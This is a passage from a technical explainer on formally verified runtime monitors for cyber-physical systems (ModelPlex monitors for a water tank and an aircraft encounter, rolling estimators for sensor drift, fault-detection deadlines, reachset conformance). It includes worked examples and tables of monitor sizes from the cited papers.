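Mitsch and Platzer also prove that the synthesis always succeeds if the model consists of a control step followed by a plant, with no loops inside either, and its differential equations are solvable. For prediction monitors, the disturbance must also be a constant added to or subtracted from the equations.

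### What each condition checks

The tank's monitor combines conditions from different parts of the model:

| Condition | Where it comes from | A cycle that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε | The controller's test | The controller orders more inflow than the free space allows |
| x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ | The solution of x′ = f | Water enters through a pipe that the model leaves out |
| x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 | The plant's condition that the level is never negative | A faulty gauge reports −0.2 litres |
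| 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε | The stopwatch and its limit | The next cycle starts after three seconds instead of two |

Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing this formula by hand. One is to require t⁺ = 0 because the program contains the assignment `t := 0`. The stopwatch keeps running after the assignment, so any cycle that took time would violate this condition. The other is to check x ≥ 0 at only one end of the cycle.

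The formula omits the safety condition x⁺ ≤ m because the safety proof already shows that the tank cannot overflow in a cycle that fits the model. The monitor only has to check whether the cycle fits.

The capacity m and the cycle limit ε are constants in the formula. The correctness theorem assumes that they do not change, and an engineer who doubts this can add a check. Quantities that appear in neither the model nor the safety condition, such as the water temperature, may change freely.

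### Three monitors and their guarantees

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which run at different points in the cycle. The *model monitor* runs as soon as new measurements arrive. The *controller monitor* and the *prediction monitor* run after the controller has chosen an action and before the action reaches the actuators. Each has its own starting formula:

```
model monitor        ⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺)
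controller monitor   ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ H)
prediction monitor   ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ H ∧ [plant_δ] J)
```

H is the plant's side condition, which for the tank is x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε. J is the invariant from the safety proof, and plant_δ is the plant with a disturbance of up to δ.

**Model monitor.** Mitsch and Platzer prove that the latest measured state is safe if the model has been proved safe, the system starts in a state that the safety proof covers, and every pair of consecutive measured states satisfies the monitor. Each pair is a transition of α*, so joining the pairs end to end gives a run of α*, and the safety proof covers all such runs. The same argument shows that the invariant J holds in the latest state, and the other two monitors rely on this.

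The theorem covers only the values in the measured states, and only at the moments when they were measured. If the gauge is wrong, the tank's true level may differ from the level that the theorem covers. The next section deals with noisy sensors.

The **controller monitor** checks only the controller's choice. For the tank, it consists of the limits on the flow and the condition x ≥ 0. If J holds when the controller runs and the choice satisfies the monitor, then the verified controller could have made the same choice, J still holds immediately afterwards, and the model's plant can run from there. The formula includes H to ensure that the plant can run. Without H, the monitor could accept a choice after which the model has no runs. The safety proof would be worthless in that state, because a claim about all runs is trivially true when there are none.

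As in Simplex, the controller can be any software, and if its output violates the monitor, the fallback controller's action replaces it. But the monitor cannot determine whether the plant will respond as expected. In their talk, Mitsch and Platzer therefore limit its guarantee to "perfect environments" and claim safety in "realistic environments" only for the prediction monitor.

**Prediction monitor.** Here the formula uses both kinds of brackets. The angle brackets require that the verified controller could have made this choice. The square brackets require that, after this choice, every run of the disturbed plant preserves J. For a disturbance bound of δ, the disturbed tank follows

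```
f − δ  ≤  x′  ≤  f + δ      for at most ε seconds
```

and the monitor adds the following condition to the controller's limits:

```
x + (f⁺ + δ) · ε  ≤  m
```

The theorem again assumes that J holds at the start of the cycle, and also that the real plant stays within δ of its equations. Under these assumptions, J holds throughout the cycle, including between measurements.

The formula could omit the controller's choice and require safety for every flow the controller might have chosen. The monitor would also be sound, but much more restrictive, since it would raise an alarm even when the controller had chosen to drain the tank.

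Mitsch and Platzer leave the disturbance out of the model they prove safe and include it only in the prediction monitor's plant. This makes the mathematics easier, because the monitor has to account for the disturbance over a single cycle, while a safety proof would have to account for it over any number of cycles.

### An inflow missing from the model

Suppose the tank holds at most 1 litre, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the tank now contains 0.4 litres. The controller may order a flow of up to (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 litres per second. An unmodelled pipe adds another 0.05 litres per second. The table compares two orders that both satisfy the controller monitor.

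| | Order of 0.25 | Order of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level the model predicts | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Level the sensor reads | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Model monitor | Fires while the tank is exactly full | Fires after the level has passed the limit |
| Prediction monitor with δ = 0.05 | Permits the order | Blocks the order |

With the order of 0.25, the reading of 1.0 does not match the predicted 0.9, so the model monitor fires before any water has spilled. With the order of 0.3, the monitor detects the same discrepancy of 0.1 litres, but the level passed the limit about 0.3 seconds before the measurement.

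This assumes that the 1-litre mark is below the rim, so that the gauge can read 1.1. If the mark is at the rim, the result is worse, because the extra water runs onto the floor, the gauge reads 1.0 as predicted, and the model monitor never fires. The theorem still holds, because the measured level of 1.0 is within the limit.

The prediction monitor prevents both outcomes. With δ = 0.05, it requires 0.4 + (f + 0.05) · 2 ≤ 1, so the flow can be at most 0.25. However, if the extra inflow stops, a controller that always fills as fast as the prediction monitor allows will settle at 0.9 litres and never use the last tenth of the tank. If the extra inflow is instead slightly higher than expected, say 0.06 litres per second, the order of 0.25 still passes the monitor and the level reaches 1.02 litres.

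If the inflow is permanent, the model monitor keeps firing and the fallback is in control most of the time. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent alarms as evidence that the model needs revising. Even without this inflow, an exact equation such as x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is too strict, because real measurements never satisfy it exactly.

A revised model includes the expected disturbance, so its monitor checks whether some disturbance within the bound could have produced the reading. The actual disturbance may fluctuate during the cycle, but Mitsch and Platzer show that the monitor only needs to check constant disturbances. With a bound of 0.05 litres per second, the level may differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 litres after two seconds, so a reading of 1.0 instead of 0.9 no longer causes an alarm. The revised model needs its own safety proof, which requires a lower limit on the flow.

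### Why the deviation must have a bound

A monitor receives measurements at separate moments. Suppose two readings, two seconds apart, are both 0.4 litres. If the level can change at any speed, it could have risen far above 1 litre between the readings and fallen back, and checking the two readings cannot rule this out.

A limit on the speed changes this. If the level can rise or fall by at most r litres per second, the highest point it can reach between the readings is

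```
(0.4 + 0.4 + 2r) / 2  =  0.4 + r
```

because the level has to spend half of the time rising and the other half coming back down. For r = 0.6, the two readings prove that the level never exceeded 1 litre. For a larger r, they do not.

The same problem occurs in general when one tries to compute which states a system can reach. Mitsch and Platzer cite Platzer and Clarke, who showed that evaluating a continuous system at individual points cannot determine this, however many points one uses. Platzer and Clarke also showed that an approximation with a guaranteed error needs a bound on the system's rates of change.

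Predictions have the same problem. If the unmodelled inflow could be arbitrarily large, no order would be safe for the next two seconds, not even draining at full capacity. A faster controller would not help, because a large enough inflow can fill the tank within any cycle, however short. Without a bound, ModelPlex still produces correct checks for the measured moments, and the fallback acts as early as the measurements allow. Mitsch and Platzer describe this as best-effort mitigation rather than guaranteed safety.

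The bound is an assumption that somebody has to justify from knowledge of the tank, because measurements can refute it but not confirm it. If the level rises by more than the bound allows, the bound is wrong. But two readings give only the average deviation between them, and the deviation may be larger in the next cycle than in any previous one.

### What a fallback can still repair

An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can respond to it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove two theorems about this. They define a fallback as any program whose choices always satisfy the controller monitor. For the tank, this includes draining at full capacity and any other flow within the limits.

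Their theorem on control violations covers a controller that chooses a forbidden action. Suppose the invariant holds and the controller orders too much inflow. If the fallback replaces the order before it reaches the valve, the bad order has no physical effect, and the invariant still holds after the cycle, provided that the plant follows its equations. This is because the replacement is a choice that the verified controller could have made, and the safety proof covers all such choices.

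Their theorem on model violations covers a physical departure, but it is much weaker than it may appear. It concerns a cycle that fits the model and ends in state μ, followed by a cycle that departs from the model and ends in state ν. The theorem shows that the invariant would hold if the fallback had acted in μ and the plant had then followed its equations, but the monitor fires in ν. In the example with a flow of 0.3, the tank holds 0.4 litres in μ and 1.1 litres in ν. The theorem establishes that a suitable order at 0.4 litres would have kept the model tank from overflowing, which is no longer useful when the tank already holds 1.1 litres.

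Mitsch and Platzer themselves state the condition about acting at the start of the violation, and their introduction stresses that a physical system offers "no way of reverting time". Yet they summarise both theorems as showing that fallback control guarantees safety when a monitor fails. This conclusion needs a further argument for physical departures.

The prediction monitor supplies part of that argument. If the previous action passed this monitor and the plant stayed within the disturbance bound, the invariant still holds when the model monitor fires. The fallback then starts from a state that the safety proof covers, such as the full tank in the example with a flow of 0.25.

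Even there, the choice of fallback matters. At 1.0 litres, the verified controller may order any flow from −1 to 0, so an order of 0 counts as a fallback under the 2018 definition. But with the unmodelled pipe still running, the tank would rise to 1.1 litres in the next cycle under that order. Draining at full capacity works, because the drain removes 1 litre per second and the pipe adds only 0.05. The fallback's orders should therefore also have to pass the prediction monitor.

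For some systems, no order would pass the prediction monitor. Suppose the tank had no drain, so that the lowest flow was 0. The model would still be safe, since its controller could stop filling. But once the real tank was full, the pipe would make it overflow no matter what the controller did. The monitor's theorem covers one cycle at a time and does not guarantee that the next cycle will have an acceptable action. Designers have to show this separately, for instance by proving that the fallback is always stronger than the disturbance.

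### The published simulation

Mitsch and Platzer tested two of the monitors on a simulated tank with the same capacity of 1 and cycle of 2 seconds. The model monitor ran at the start of each cycle, and the controller monitor ran after the controller made its choice.

The simulated controller ordered a constant flow for its first three cycles. By the start of the third cycle, at 4 seconds, that flow was too high for the space left in the tank. The controller monitor rejected the flow, and the fallback drained the tank. Normal operation then continued until 12 seconds, when an unmodelled inflow of 1/20 began. The model monitor detected the inflow at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the level within its limit.

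The flow given for the first phase cannot be right. The article states it as 5(m − x₀)/(2ε) = 5/2, where x₀ is the starting level. With m = 1 and ε = 2, this expression is at most 5/4 for any starting level from empty to full. Both 5/4 and 5/2 would also exceed the controller's limit in the first cycle, which is only 0.5 even for an empty tank. The factor 5/2 is probably upside down. With 2/5 instead, an empty tank would fill at 0.2 litres per second and hold 0.4 litres after 2 seconds and 0.8 after 4. The limit would then be 0.1, so the controller monitor would reject the order at that point, as the article describes.

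The simulation shows why a system needs both monitors. The controller monitor could not detect the extra inflow, because every order during that phase was within its limit. Without the controller monitor, the model monitor would have detected the excessive order one cycle later, after the water had flowed. The simulation did not include a prediction monitor, and Mitsch and Platzer note that the fallback succeeded because the disturbance was small. An equally small disturbance can cause an overflow when the tank has less spare room, as the order of 0.3 shows.

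### Monitor sizes and synthesis times

A monitor has to be small enough to run in every cycle, and its synthesis has to finish. Mitsch and Platzer synthesised monitors for the tank and for four models from earlier verification work: adaptive cruise control, a car that obeys variable speed limits, the European Train Control System and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. They used two provers, KeYmaera 3 and the newer KeYmaera X. KeYmaera 3 splits a proof into many branches and repeats similar conditions across them. Mathematica then removed the repetitions, but that simplification was unverified, so KeYmaera 3 had to prove the result correct again. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place, so it produces fewer repetitions and constructs the correctness proof as it goes.

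The table shows the results for controller monitors. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The times appear to be in seconds, on a 2.4 GHz laptop-class processor.

| Model | Size, KeYmaera 3 | Size, KeYmaera X | Synthesis, KeYmaera 3 | Second proof, KeYmaera 3 | Synthesis, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 12.7 | over 1,000 | 3.3 |
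| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 23.5 | over 1,000 | 23.4 |
| Speed limits | 2,452 | 163 | 0.6 (plus manual work) | 204.9 | 2.1 |

Most of the saving comes from avoiding the second proof, which took 226,543 steps for speed limits. The KeYmaera X times are for the faster of two methods. The slower one searches the whole formula for the next place to apply an axiom, and for speed limits it took 30.4 instead of 2.1. Only the KeYmaera 3 results include the train control monitor, which has 153 operators.

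A modern processor can evaluate even the larger controller monitors in microseconds, since they take only a few hundred or a few thousand arithmetic operations. Model monitors were a bigger problem for KeYmaera 3 because they also include the plant. The water tank's model monitor had 32 operators, but the one for cruise control had 1,111 and the one for speed limits had 19,850. The last two were too large for Mathematica to simplify.

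In 2016, KeYmaera X could not yet synthesise most monitors that involve the plant. It did not support differential inequalities such as f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, or arbitrary differential equations, inside angle brackets. It produced only one model monitor, for the tank, and no prediction monitors. The only prediction monitor in the evaluation, also for the tank, came from KeYmaera 3. That monitor had 43 operators, and 31 of the 135 proof steps were manual.

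By 2018, Mitsch and Platzer were using KeYmaera X to synthesise model monitors for the tank, train control, road traffic, the ground robot and an aircraft encounter. The tank's monitor had shrunk from 58 operators to 19, the same number as in the formula derived above. KeYmaera X could now also handle versions of these models with imprecise actuators, where the actual flow or acceleration differs from what the controller commands by an unknown amount that stays constant during a cycle. Because the amount is constant, an ordinary differential equation can describe the disturbance, and the prover does not need a differential inequality.

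They also simulated 100 runs of 50 cycles each for the tank, train and aircraft models, with random actuator disturbances. The monitors classified every cycle correctly when the sensors were exact. This is a consistency check on the synthesis, because the simulated behaviour also came from hybrid programs.

Quantifier elimination remained the slowest step for the hardest case, a ground robot with uncertain sensors, taking about 19 of the 32 minutes of synthesis. The resulting monitor had 10,980 operators because the prover stopped simplifying it after two minutes. The evaluation covered model monitors, so it does not show how well KeYmaera X can synthesise prediction monitors, the only ones that would have stopped the order of 0.3 in time.

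## An aircraft encounter: noisy sensors and slow drift

Real measurements never satisfy an exact equation such as the water tank's x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so in 2018 Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to sensors and actuators with bounded errors. In their running example, a pilot has to avoid an intruder aircraft whose speed is known only approximately.

### Two aircraft and two manoeuvres

The model uses coordinates centered on the pilot's own aircraft, which flies at speed 1. The intruder is x units ahead and y units to the left, and it flies straight at a constant speed v. The angle between the two headings is θ. The pilot can fly straight (turning rate w = 0) or circle to the left (w = 1). The symbol ∪ below means that the program takes one branch or the other.

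```
ctrl      =  (w := 0; ?Straight)  ∪  (w := 1; ?Circle)
plant     =  { x′ = v·cos θ − 1 + w·y,  y′ = v·sin θ − w·x,  θ′ = −w }

Straight  :  v·x·sin θ − (v·cos θ − 1)·y  >  1 + v
Circle    :  x·sin θ − y·cos θ + cos θ  >  2
```

The safety condition is x² + y² > 0, which means the two aircraft are never at the same point. The controller's tests are stricter. The left side of Straight is the distance at which the aircraft will pass each other, multiplied by their relative speed. Since the relative speed is at most 1 + v, the test guarantees that they pass more than 1 unit apart. The left side of Circle is the distance from the centre of the pilot's circle to the intruder's line of flight. The circle has a radius of 1, so this test also keeps the aircraft more than 1 unit apart.

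Suppose the intruder is 10 units ahead and 3 units to the right, crossing from right to left at a speed of 0.5. With θ at 90 degrees, Straight becomes 10v − 3 > 1 + v, which holds for any speed above 0.44, so the pilot may fly straight on. Circling is also safe at any intruder speed, because the intruder's path is 10 units from the centre of the circle.

For the tank, KeYmaera X solves the equation and inserts the result. It cannot do this for a circling aircraft because the solution contains sines and cosines. Instead, it uses the safety proof, which establishes that the left side of Straight stays constant during straight flight and the left side of Circle during a circle. The monitor checks that the relevant quantity is the same before and after the cycle. In straight flight, it also checks that the heading has not changed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that these conditions are enough to preserve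 the invariant.

The resulting check is looser than the model in that it can accept a position the intruder should reach only later. After one unit of time, the crossing intruder should be 9 units ahead and 2.5 to the right, but the monitor would also accept 8 ahead and 2 to the right, where it should be after two. Missing this departure does no harm, because the aircraft will still pass at the same distance.

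In every other respect the check is far too strict. At the correct position, the left side of Straight is 2, its starting value. If the sensor reports 9.01 units ahead instead of 9, the left side becomes 2.005 and the monitor fires.

### When the aircraft turns less than the pilot ordered

An aircraft seldom turns at exactly the rate its pilot has ordered. The order is on record, but nobody measures the actual turning rate directly, so the monitor has to infer it from the motion that followed. Let `goal` again stand for the condition that the model ends in the newly measured state. The monitor's starting formula changes as follows:

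```
perfect actuators     ⟨α⟩ goal
imperfect actuators   ⟨α⟩ ∃w⁺ goal
```

With the added ∃w⁺, the monitor accepts a new position and heading if a single turning rate within the disturbance bound could have produced both. For example, if the pilot orders a rate of 1 and the heading changes by 0.9 radians in one unit of time, the actual rate may have been 0.9. If no allowed rate fits both, the monitor raises an alarm.

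Mitsch and Platzer prove that satisfying the monitor preserves the invariant here too, provided that the invariant does not mention the unmeasured turning rate and the safety proof is about the disturbed model.

The paper's example fails the proof requirement, at least as printed. Its model allows the actual turning rate to be anything from 0 up to Δ times the order, so an aircraft that should be circling may fly straight ahead. Suppose both aircraft fly at speed 1, and the intruder is 5 units ahead and 5 to the right, crossing to the left. Circle holds, since 5 is greater than 2, and the pilot orders a turn. If the aircraft does not respond, the two collide after 5 units of time, and the whole flight fits the model. A usable version would need a lower limit on the actual turning rate and a correspondingly stricter test.

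### All possible speeds for the controller, one for the monitor

Sensor error makes the problem harder because the controller bases its decision on the measured speed. Let v̂ be the intruder's measured speed and Δ the sensor's largest possible error. If v̂ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the true speed may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Flying straight is safe only above 0.44. At 0.4 the aircraft would pass 0.93 units apart, which is less than the margin the test is meant to guarantee, so the pilot now has to circle.

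The revised controller therefore applies its tests to every speed within Δ of the reading. The monitor needs only a single speed that works:

```
controller   w := 0;  ?( Straight holds for all v from v̂ − Δ to v̂ + Δ )
monitor      ∃v ( v̂ − Δ ≤ v ≤ v̂ + Δ  ∧  ⟨α⟩ ∃v⁺ goal )
```

The controller's standard is too strict for the monitor. Suppose the speed reads 0.5 and then 0.6. A true speed of 0.55 is consistent with both readings, but 0.4 is not, because the second reading would then be off by 0.2. A monitor that required every candidate speed to fit both readings would raise an alarm on this ordinary noise.

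But the speed that satisfies the monitor may not be the real one. For example, the monitor may find that 0.55 fits when the intruder is flying at 0.51. The "for all" in the controller accounts for this difference. Mitsch and Platzer call a program contraction-safe if, whenever the invariant holds for all true values compatible with the current reading, it also holds for all true values compatible with the next one. With such a program, it does not matter which candidate the monitor finds. The patent *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021) claims the same combination of an offline proof about all potential true values and an online check for some of them.

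Mitsch and Platzer leave the design of contraction-safe controllers to other research, and for many systems it is the harder part.

The guarantee assumes non-faulty sensors, meaning sensors whose error never exceeds Δ. Mitsch and Platzer expect sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to remove faults and outliers beforehand. A sensor with a constant error larger than Δ can defeat the whole arrangement. If the intruder flies at 0.4 and the sensor always reads 0.55, the readings agree perfectly with each other and the monitor never fires, while the controller plans for speeds from 0.45 to 0.65 and flies straight on. (Camera-based perception, covered in a later section, can fail like this.)

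### Drift that passes every pairwise check

In the model, the intruder's speed is constant. Two consecutive readings can therefore differ by at most 2Δ, or 0.2, which happens when one is 0.1 too low and the other 0.1 too high. The monitor accepts any smaller change because it is consistent with some constant speed.

The monitor compares only two readings at a time, so it starts afresh in every cycle. In Mitsch and Platzer's illustration, the true speed is 0.5 and the readings scatter around it in cycles 0 to 5. The monitor accepts the speed's drift away from 0.5 in cycles 6 and 7 and fires only in cycle 8, when a single step exceeds 0.2.

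A slower drift would never trigger it. Each reading may differ from the previous one by 2Δ, so after n steps the latest may differ from the first by 2Δn. The first and last readings may each be wrong by Δ as well. The true speed can therefore change by

```
2Δn + 2Δ  =  2Δ(n + 1)
```

without any pair of readings looking wrong. After ten cycles with Δ = 0.1, this comes to 2.2, so an intruder that started at 0.5 could be flying at 2.7.

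The safety theorem for the pairwise monitor still holds in this case, because the controller allows for every speed near the newest reading, but it guarantees safety only up to that reading. The pilot chose the current manoeuvre assuming that the intruder's speed would not change. Evidence against that assumption has built up over several cycles, but it is in readings that the monitor no longer uses.

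### Keeping the history in two numbers

Storing all past readings would solve the problem, but the monitor's work would grow with every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer store two numbers instead, l and u, which say how far below and above the current reading the true speed can be. When a new reading v̂ replaces the old reading v̂₀, the *rolling estimator* updates the old limits l₀ and u₀:

```
l  =  max( −Δ,  v̂₀ − v̂ + l₀ )
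u  =  min(  Δ,  v̂₀ − v̂ + u₀ )
```

This keeps only the speeds that fit the new reading and all earlier ones. If l exceeds u, no constant speed fits the whole record and the monitor fires. The readings below are made up to show the effect. The true speed is 0.5 up to cycle 3 and then rises by 0.1 per cycle.

| Cycle | Reading | Change | Speeds that fit this reading | Speeds that fit all readings so far |
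|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | +0.06 | 0.46 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.33 to 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.52 | +0.09 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.62 | +0.10 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

No change exceeds 0.2, so the pairwise monitor accepts every row. The rolling monitor fires in cycle 5, one cycle after the first drifted reading.

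Noise helps here because the readings of 0.56 and 0.43, though both fairly inaccurate, err in opposite directions and together rule out most of the original range. This also helps the controller, because its tests now have to hold only for the remaining speeds. By cycle 2, the lowest possible speed is 0.46, which would be enough to let the pilot fly straight in the earlier encounter, with the intruder 10 units ahead and 3 to the right. The pairwise version has to keep its full margin of Δ for the whole flight.

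For a quantity that changes during the cycle, such as a position, the estimator also adds the change the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer require that the interval never grows from one cycle to the next. They prove that a satisfied rolling monitor preserves the invariant if the controller is safe for every value in the interval.

### Monitor sizes and error rates

The words "there is a speed" add another quantifier for KeYmaera X to eliminate, and elimination is slow on large formulas. Mitsch and Platzer speed this up with two rewriting steps. They split "some v satisfies A or B" into "some v satisfies A, or some v satisfies B", which gives a small problem for each manoeuvre. They also move every condition that does not mention v outside the quantifier. This helps a good deal because a controller has access only to readings, and few of its conditions mention the true value.

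The table gives the size of the finished model monitors in operators, along with their accuracy in simulation when the sensors were noisy.

| Model | Size, exact sensors | Size, noisy sensors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft encounter | 46 | 169 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Water tank | 19 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 74 | 206 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Road traffic | 197 | 877 | not simulated | not simulated |

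Mitsch and Platzer count non-alarms as positives when defining precision and recall, whereas fault detection usually counts alarms as positives. Precision is the share of non-alarms that were correct, so a value below 1 means the monitor missed departures. Recall, on the standard definition, is the share of cycles without a departure in which the monitor raised no alarm, so a value below 1 means it raised false alarms.

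On that reading, the aircraft monitor missed nothing but raised a false alarm in about one of every five normal cycles, which a pilot would not tolerate for long. However, that figure comes from only 5 runs of 15 cycles, compared with 100 runs of 50 cycles for the tank and the train. The tank is more worrying for safety, because about 6% of the cycles in which its monitor raised no alarm should have triggered one. Mitsch and Platzer do not explain what caused either kind of error.

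The simulations also provide little evidence about drift, because each sensor error was independent of the previous one. The synthesis procedure Mitsch and Platzer describe for noisy sensors produces the pairwise check. The case for the rolling estimator therefore rests on its theorem and the worked example.

### How long a departure can stay hidden

Even the rolling monitor can take a long time to fire. Suppose it has narrowed the speed to between 0.46 and 0.53, the true speed is 0.5, and the intruder then accelerates by 0.01 per cycle. In the worst case, the sensor's errors hide the change. The readings stay at 0.53 until the true speed reaches 0.63, and from then on they are 0.1 too low. Every reading is compatible with a constant speed of 0.53 until the true speed passes 0.73, so the monitor does not fire for 23 cycles. The monitor limits how large a hidden drift can become, but how long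 it takes to detect the drift depends on how fast the intruder accelerates.

*Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) shows how to compute a deadline for detecting a fault that can be described in advance. It builds on *model invalidation*, which determines whether a model could have produced an entire record of inputs and noisy measurements. Control engineers first used model invalidation to reject bad models before designing controllers around them.

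Their models run in discrete time and switch between several modes, such as "pump on" and "pump off". Each mode has linear equations with a constant term, and the monitor does not observe which mode is active. For a record of N samples, the unknowns are the true states, the measurement errors, the uncertain parameters and the sequence of modes. Harirchi and Ozay turn the search for them into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

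1. Each mode gets a variable for each sample, equal to 1 if the mode is active and 0 if not. Exactly one mode must be active at a time.
2. The equations of the active mode must hold. For the other modes, a very large constant loosens the equations so much that they exclude nothing.
3. An uncertain parameter multiplied by an unknown state would make the problem nonlinear, so a new variable replaces the product, with limits that depend on the size of the state.
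4. A solver looks for values that satisfy everything. If it finds some, they are a possible explanation of the record. If it proves that there are none, the model is invalid for this record and the monitor raises an alarm.

Like the aircraft monitor, this monitor tests whether some hidden values explain the readings, but it does so for a whole stretch of time at once. It produces no false alarms as long as the healthy system stays within the model's bounds. However, the record and the program both grow with every sample, so in practice the monitor can keep only the last T samples.

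A short window can miss slow faults, as the pairwise check does with a window of two. Harirchi and Ozay therefore define a fault as *T-detectable* if no record of T samples could come from both the healthy model and the faulty one. If such a fault is permanent, a monitor with a window of T samples is certain to detect it within T samples of its onset.

For the intruder, one can work out T by hand. The healthy model has a constant speed, the faulty one gains a units of speed per sample, and both sensors have an error of up to Δ. A constant speed and a changing speed can produce the same readings only if they are never more than 2Δ apart. A constant speed placed in the middle achieves this as long as the total change is at most 4Δ. Over T samples, the speed changes by (T − 1)a, so the fault is T-detectable when

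```
(T − 1) · a  >  4Δ
```

With Δ = 0.1, an acceleration of 0.1 per sample gives T = 6, and 0.01 per sample gives T = 42. A window of two samples guarantees detection only if the speed jumps by more than 0.4.

For larger systems, a computer does this before the system runs. It puts the healthy and the faulty model into a single program, with the same inputs and measurements, and looks for a solution. If one exists, some record of length T fits both models, so T is too small. The computer then increases T by one and tries again until no solution exists.

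### A valve stuck halfway

Harirchi and Ozay test the method on a simulated building with four rooms. Two pumps send warm water past two concrete slabs, which heat the rooms. The model includes six temperatures, one for each room and slab, sampled every five minutes. Measurements may be off by 0.05 degrees, and the outdoor temperature may vary by half a degree. In the faulty model, the second pump's valve sticks halfway, which halves the heat transfer to one slab. All temperatures can stay within their usual range, so a simple threshold alarm may never go off.

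The computation gave T = 8, a worst-case delay of 40 minutes, and took 37 seconds. An earlier method by Harirchi and Ozay took 10,008 seconds, nearly three hours, to get the same result. In a simulated run, the fault began at sample 51 and the monitor detected it at sample 53. The eight-sample deadline is for the worst combination of errors, which seldom occurs by chance.

They then removed sensors to see which ones mattered:

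| Measured temperatures | T, no noise or uncertainty | T, with noise and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Both slabs, all four rooms | 1 | 6 |
| Second slab, all four rooms | 1 | 6 |
| All four rooms | 2 | over 100 |
| Both slabs, rooms 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second slab, rooms 1 and 3 | 2 | 7 |

(The first row gives 6 where the text gives 8 for what looks like the same set-up, and Harirchi and Ozay do not explain the difference.) Without a sensor in either slab, the delay rises from two samples to more than 100, or over eight hours. Three well-placed sensors give a far shorter delay than four in the rooms. A designer can learn this before installing anything, which may be the most practical use of the method.

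Some faults have no finite T. Suppose the valve can still close but opens only halfway. As long as the second pump stays off, the faulty building behaves exactly like the healthy one, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Harirchi and Ozay address this with *weak detectability*, which measures T only from an event that exposes the fault. If the second pump is on in the first sample of the window, T is again 8. In their simulation, the fault stayed hidden for the first 30 samples, while the pump was off, and the monitor detected it as soon as the pump came on.

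Showing that no finite T exists is hard in general. Harirchi and Ozay prove that the search can stop at T = 2n + 1 for two models that each have a single mode, n state variables and no noise, inputs or uncertainty. If some record of that length still fits both models, no finite T exists.

The deadline applies only to modelled faults. An unforeseen departure may also make the program unsolvable, and any alarm is then genuine, but there is no limit on how long the alarm takes. The deadline also holds for attacks if the attack model describes what the attacker can do. T is calculated for the worst combination of errors, so an attacker cannot delay detection beyond T by hiding within the noise. Harirchi and Ozay model corrupted sensors in this way, with one mode for each set of sensors under attack, which relaxes the aircraft example's assumption that sensors are not faulty.

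A deadline for detection does not by itself guarantee safety. An intruder that accelerates by 0.01 per sample may go undetected for 41 samples, during which its speed changes by 0.4. The controller stays safe during that time only if its margin covers a change that large, but the margin in the aircraft example covers only 0.1.

### Reachset conformance testing

Reachset conformance testing also uses a model and recorded measurements, but its criterion is weaker. The tester takes the inputs and initial state from a recorded run and computes the set of all outputs the model could produce at each moment. The model passes if every measurement lies in the set for its moment, even if no single run of the model could produce all the measurements.

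Suppose the intruder's constant speed is known to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the sensor error is at most 0.1. At every moment, the possible readings range from 0.3 to 0.7. A record with a reading of 0.3 followed by one of 0.7 passes the reachset test, because both are in range. Model invalidation and the pairwise monitor both reject it, because the first reading requires a speed of 0.4 and the second a speed of 0.6, but the speed is supposed to be constant. The reachset test would therefore be poor at detecting an intruder that changes speed, but it can still support a safety argument, because a system whose outputs always stay within the model's reachable sets cannot produce an unsafe output that the model rules out.

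Mitsch and Platzer object mainly that computing reachable sets while the system runs takes a hard-to-predict amount of time, whereas a ModelPlex monitor only evaluates a formula prepared in advance. The objection also applies to model invalidation, which solves an optimisation problem at every sample. Unpredictable computing time is easy to accept when samples are five minutes apart, as in the building, but much harder to accept for an aircraft.

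Other conformance relations also allow for errors in timing. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (2016) defines one with separate bounds on time and value, which suits systems that switch abruptly. If a valve closes a tenth of a second late, the flow is completely wrong during the delay, and a bound on values alone would have to be very large to allow it.

Reachset conformance can also help choose the bounds the other methods depend on. For robots that make and break contact with objects, *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) searches for the model parameters and error bounds that give the smallest reachable sets still containing every measurement. The same approach could replace a guessed Δ with one fitted to data, although a fitted bound is only certain to cover the recorded runs.

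## A ground robot: from monitor formula to running code

A ModelPlex monitor is a formula over real numbers, but a robot's processor stores numbers in a fixed number of bits and has to round most of them. The robot also needs a program that reads the sensors, evaluates the formula in every cycle and passes the result to the motors. If somebody writes that program by hand, a rounding error or a mixed-up variable can invalidate the guarantee. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a chain of tools that starts with a safety proof in KeYmaera X and ends with machine code. Different provers handle different stages:

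| Stage | What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every run of the model is safe | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox, a program containing the monitors and the fallback | Every run that passes the checks on the plant is safe | KeYmaera X |
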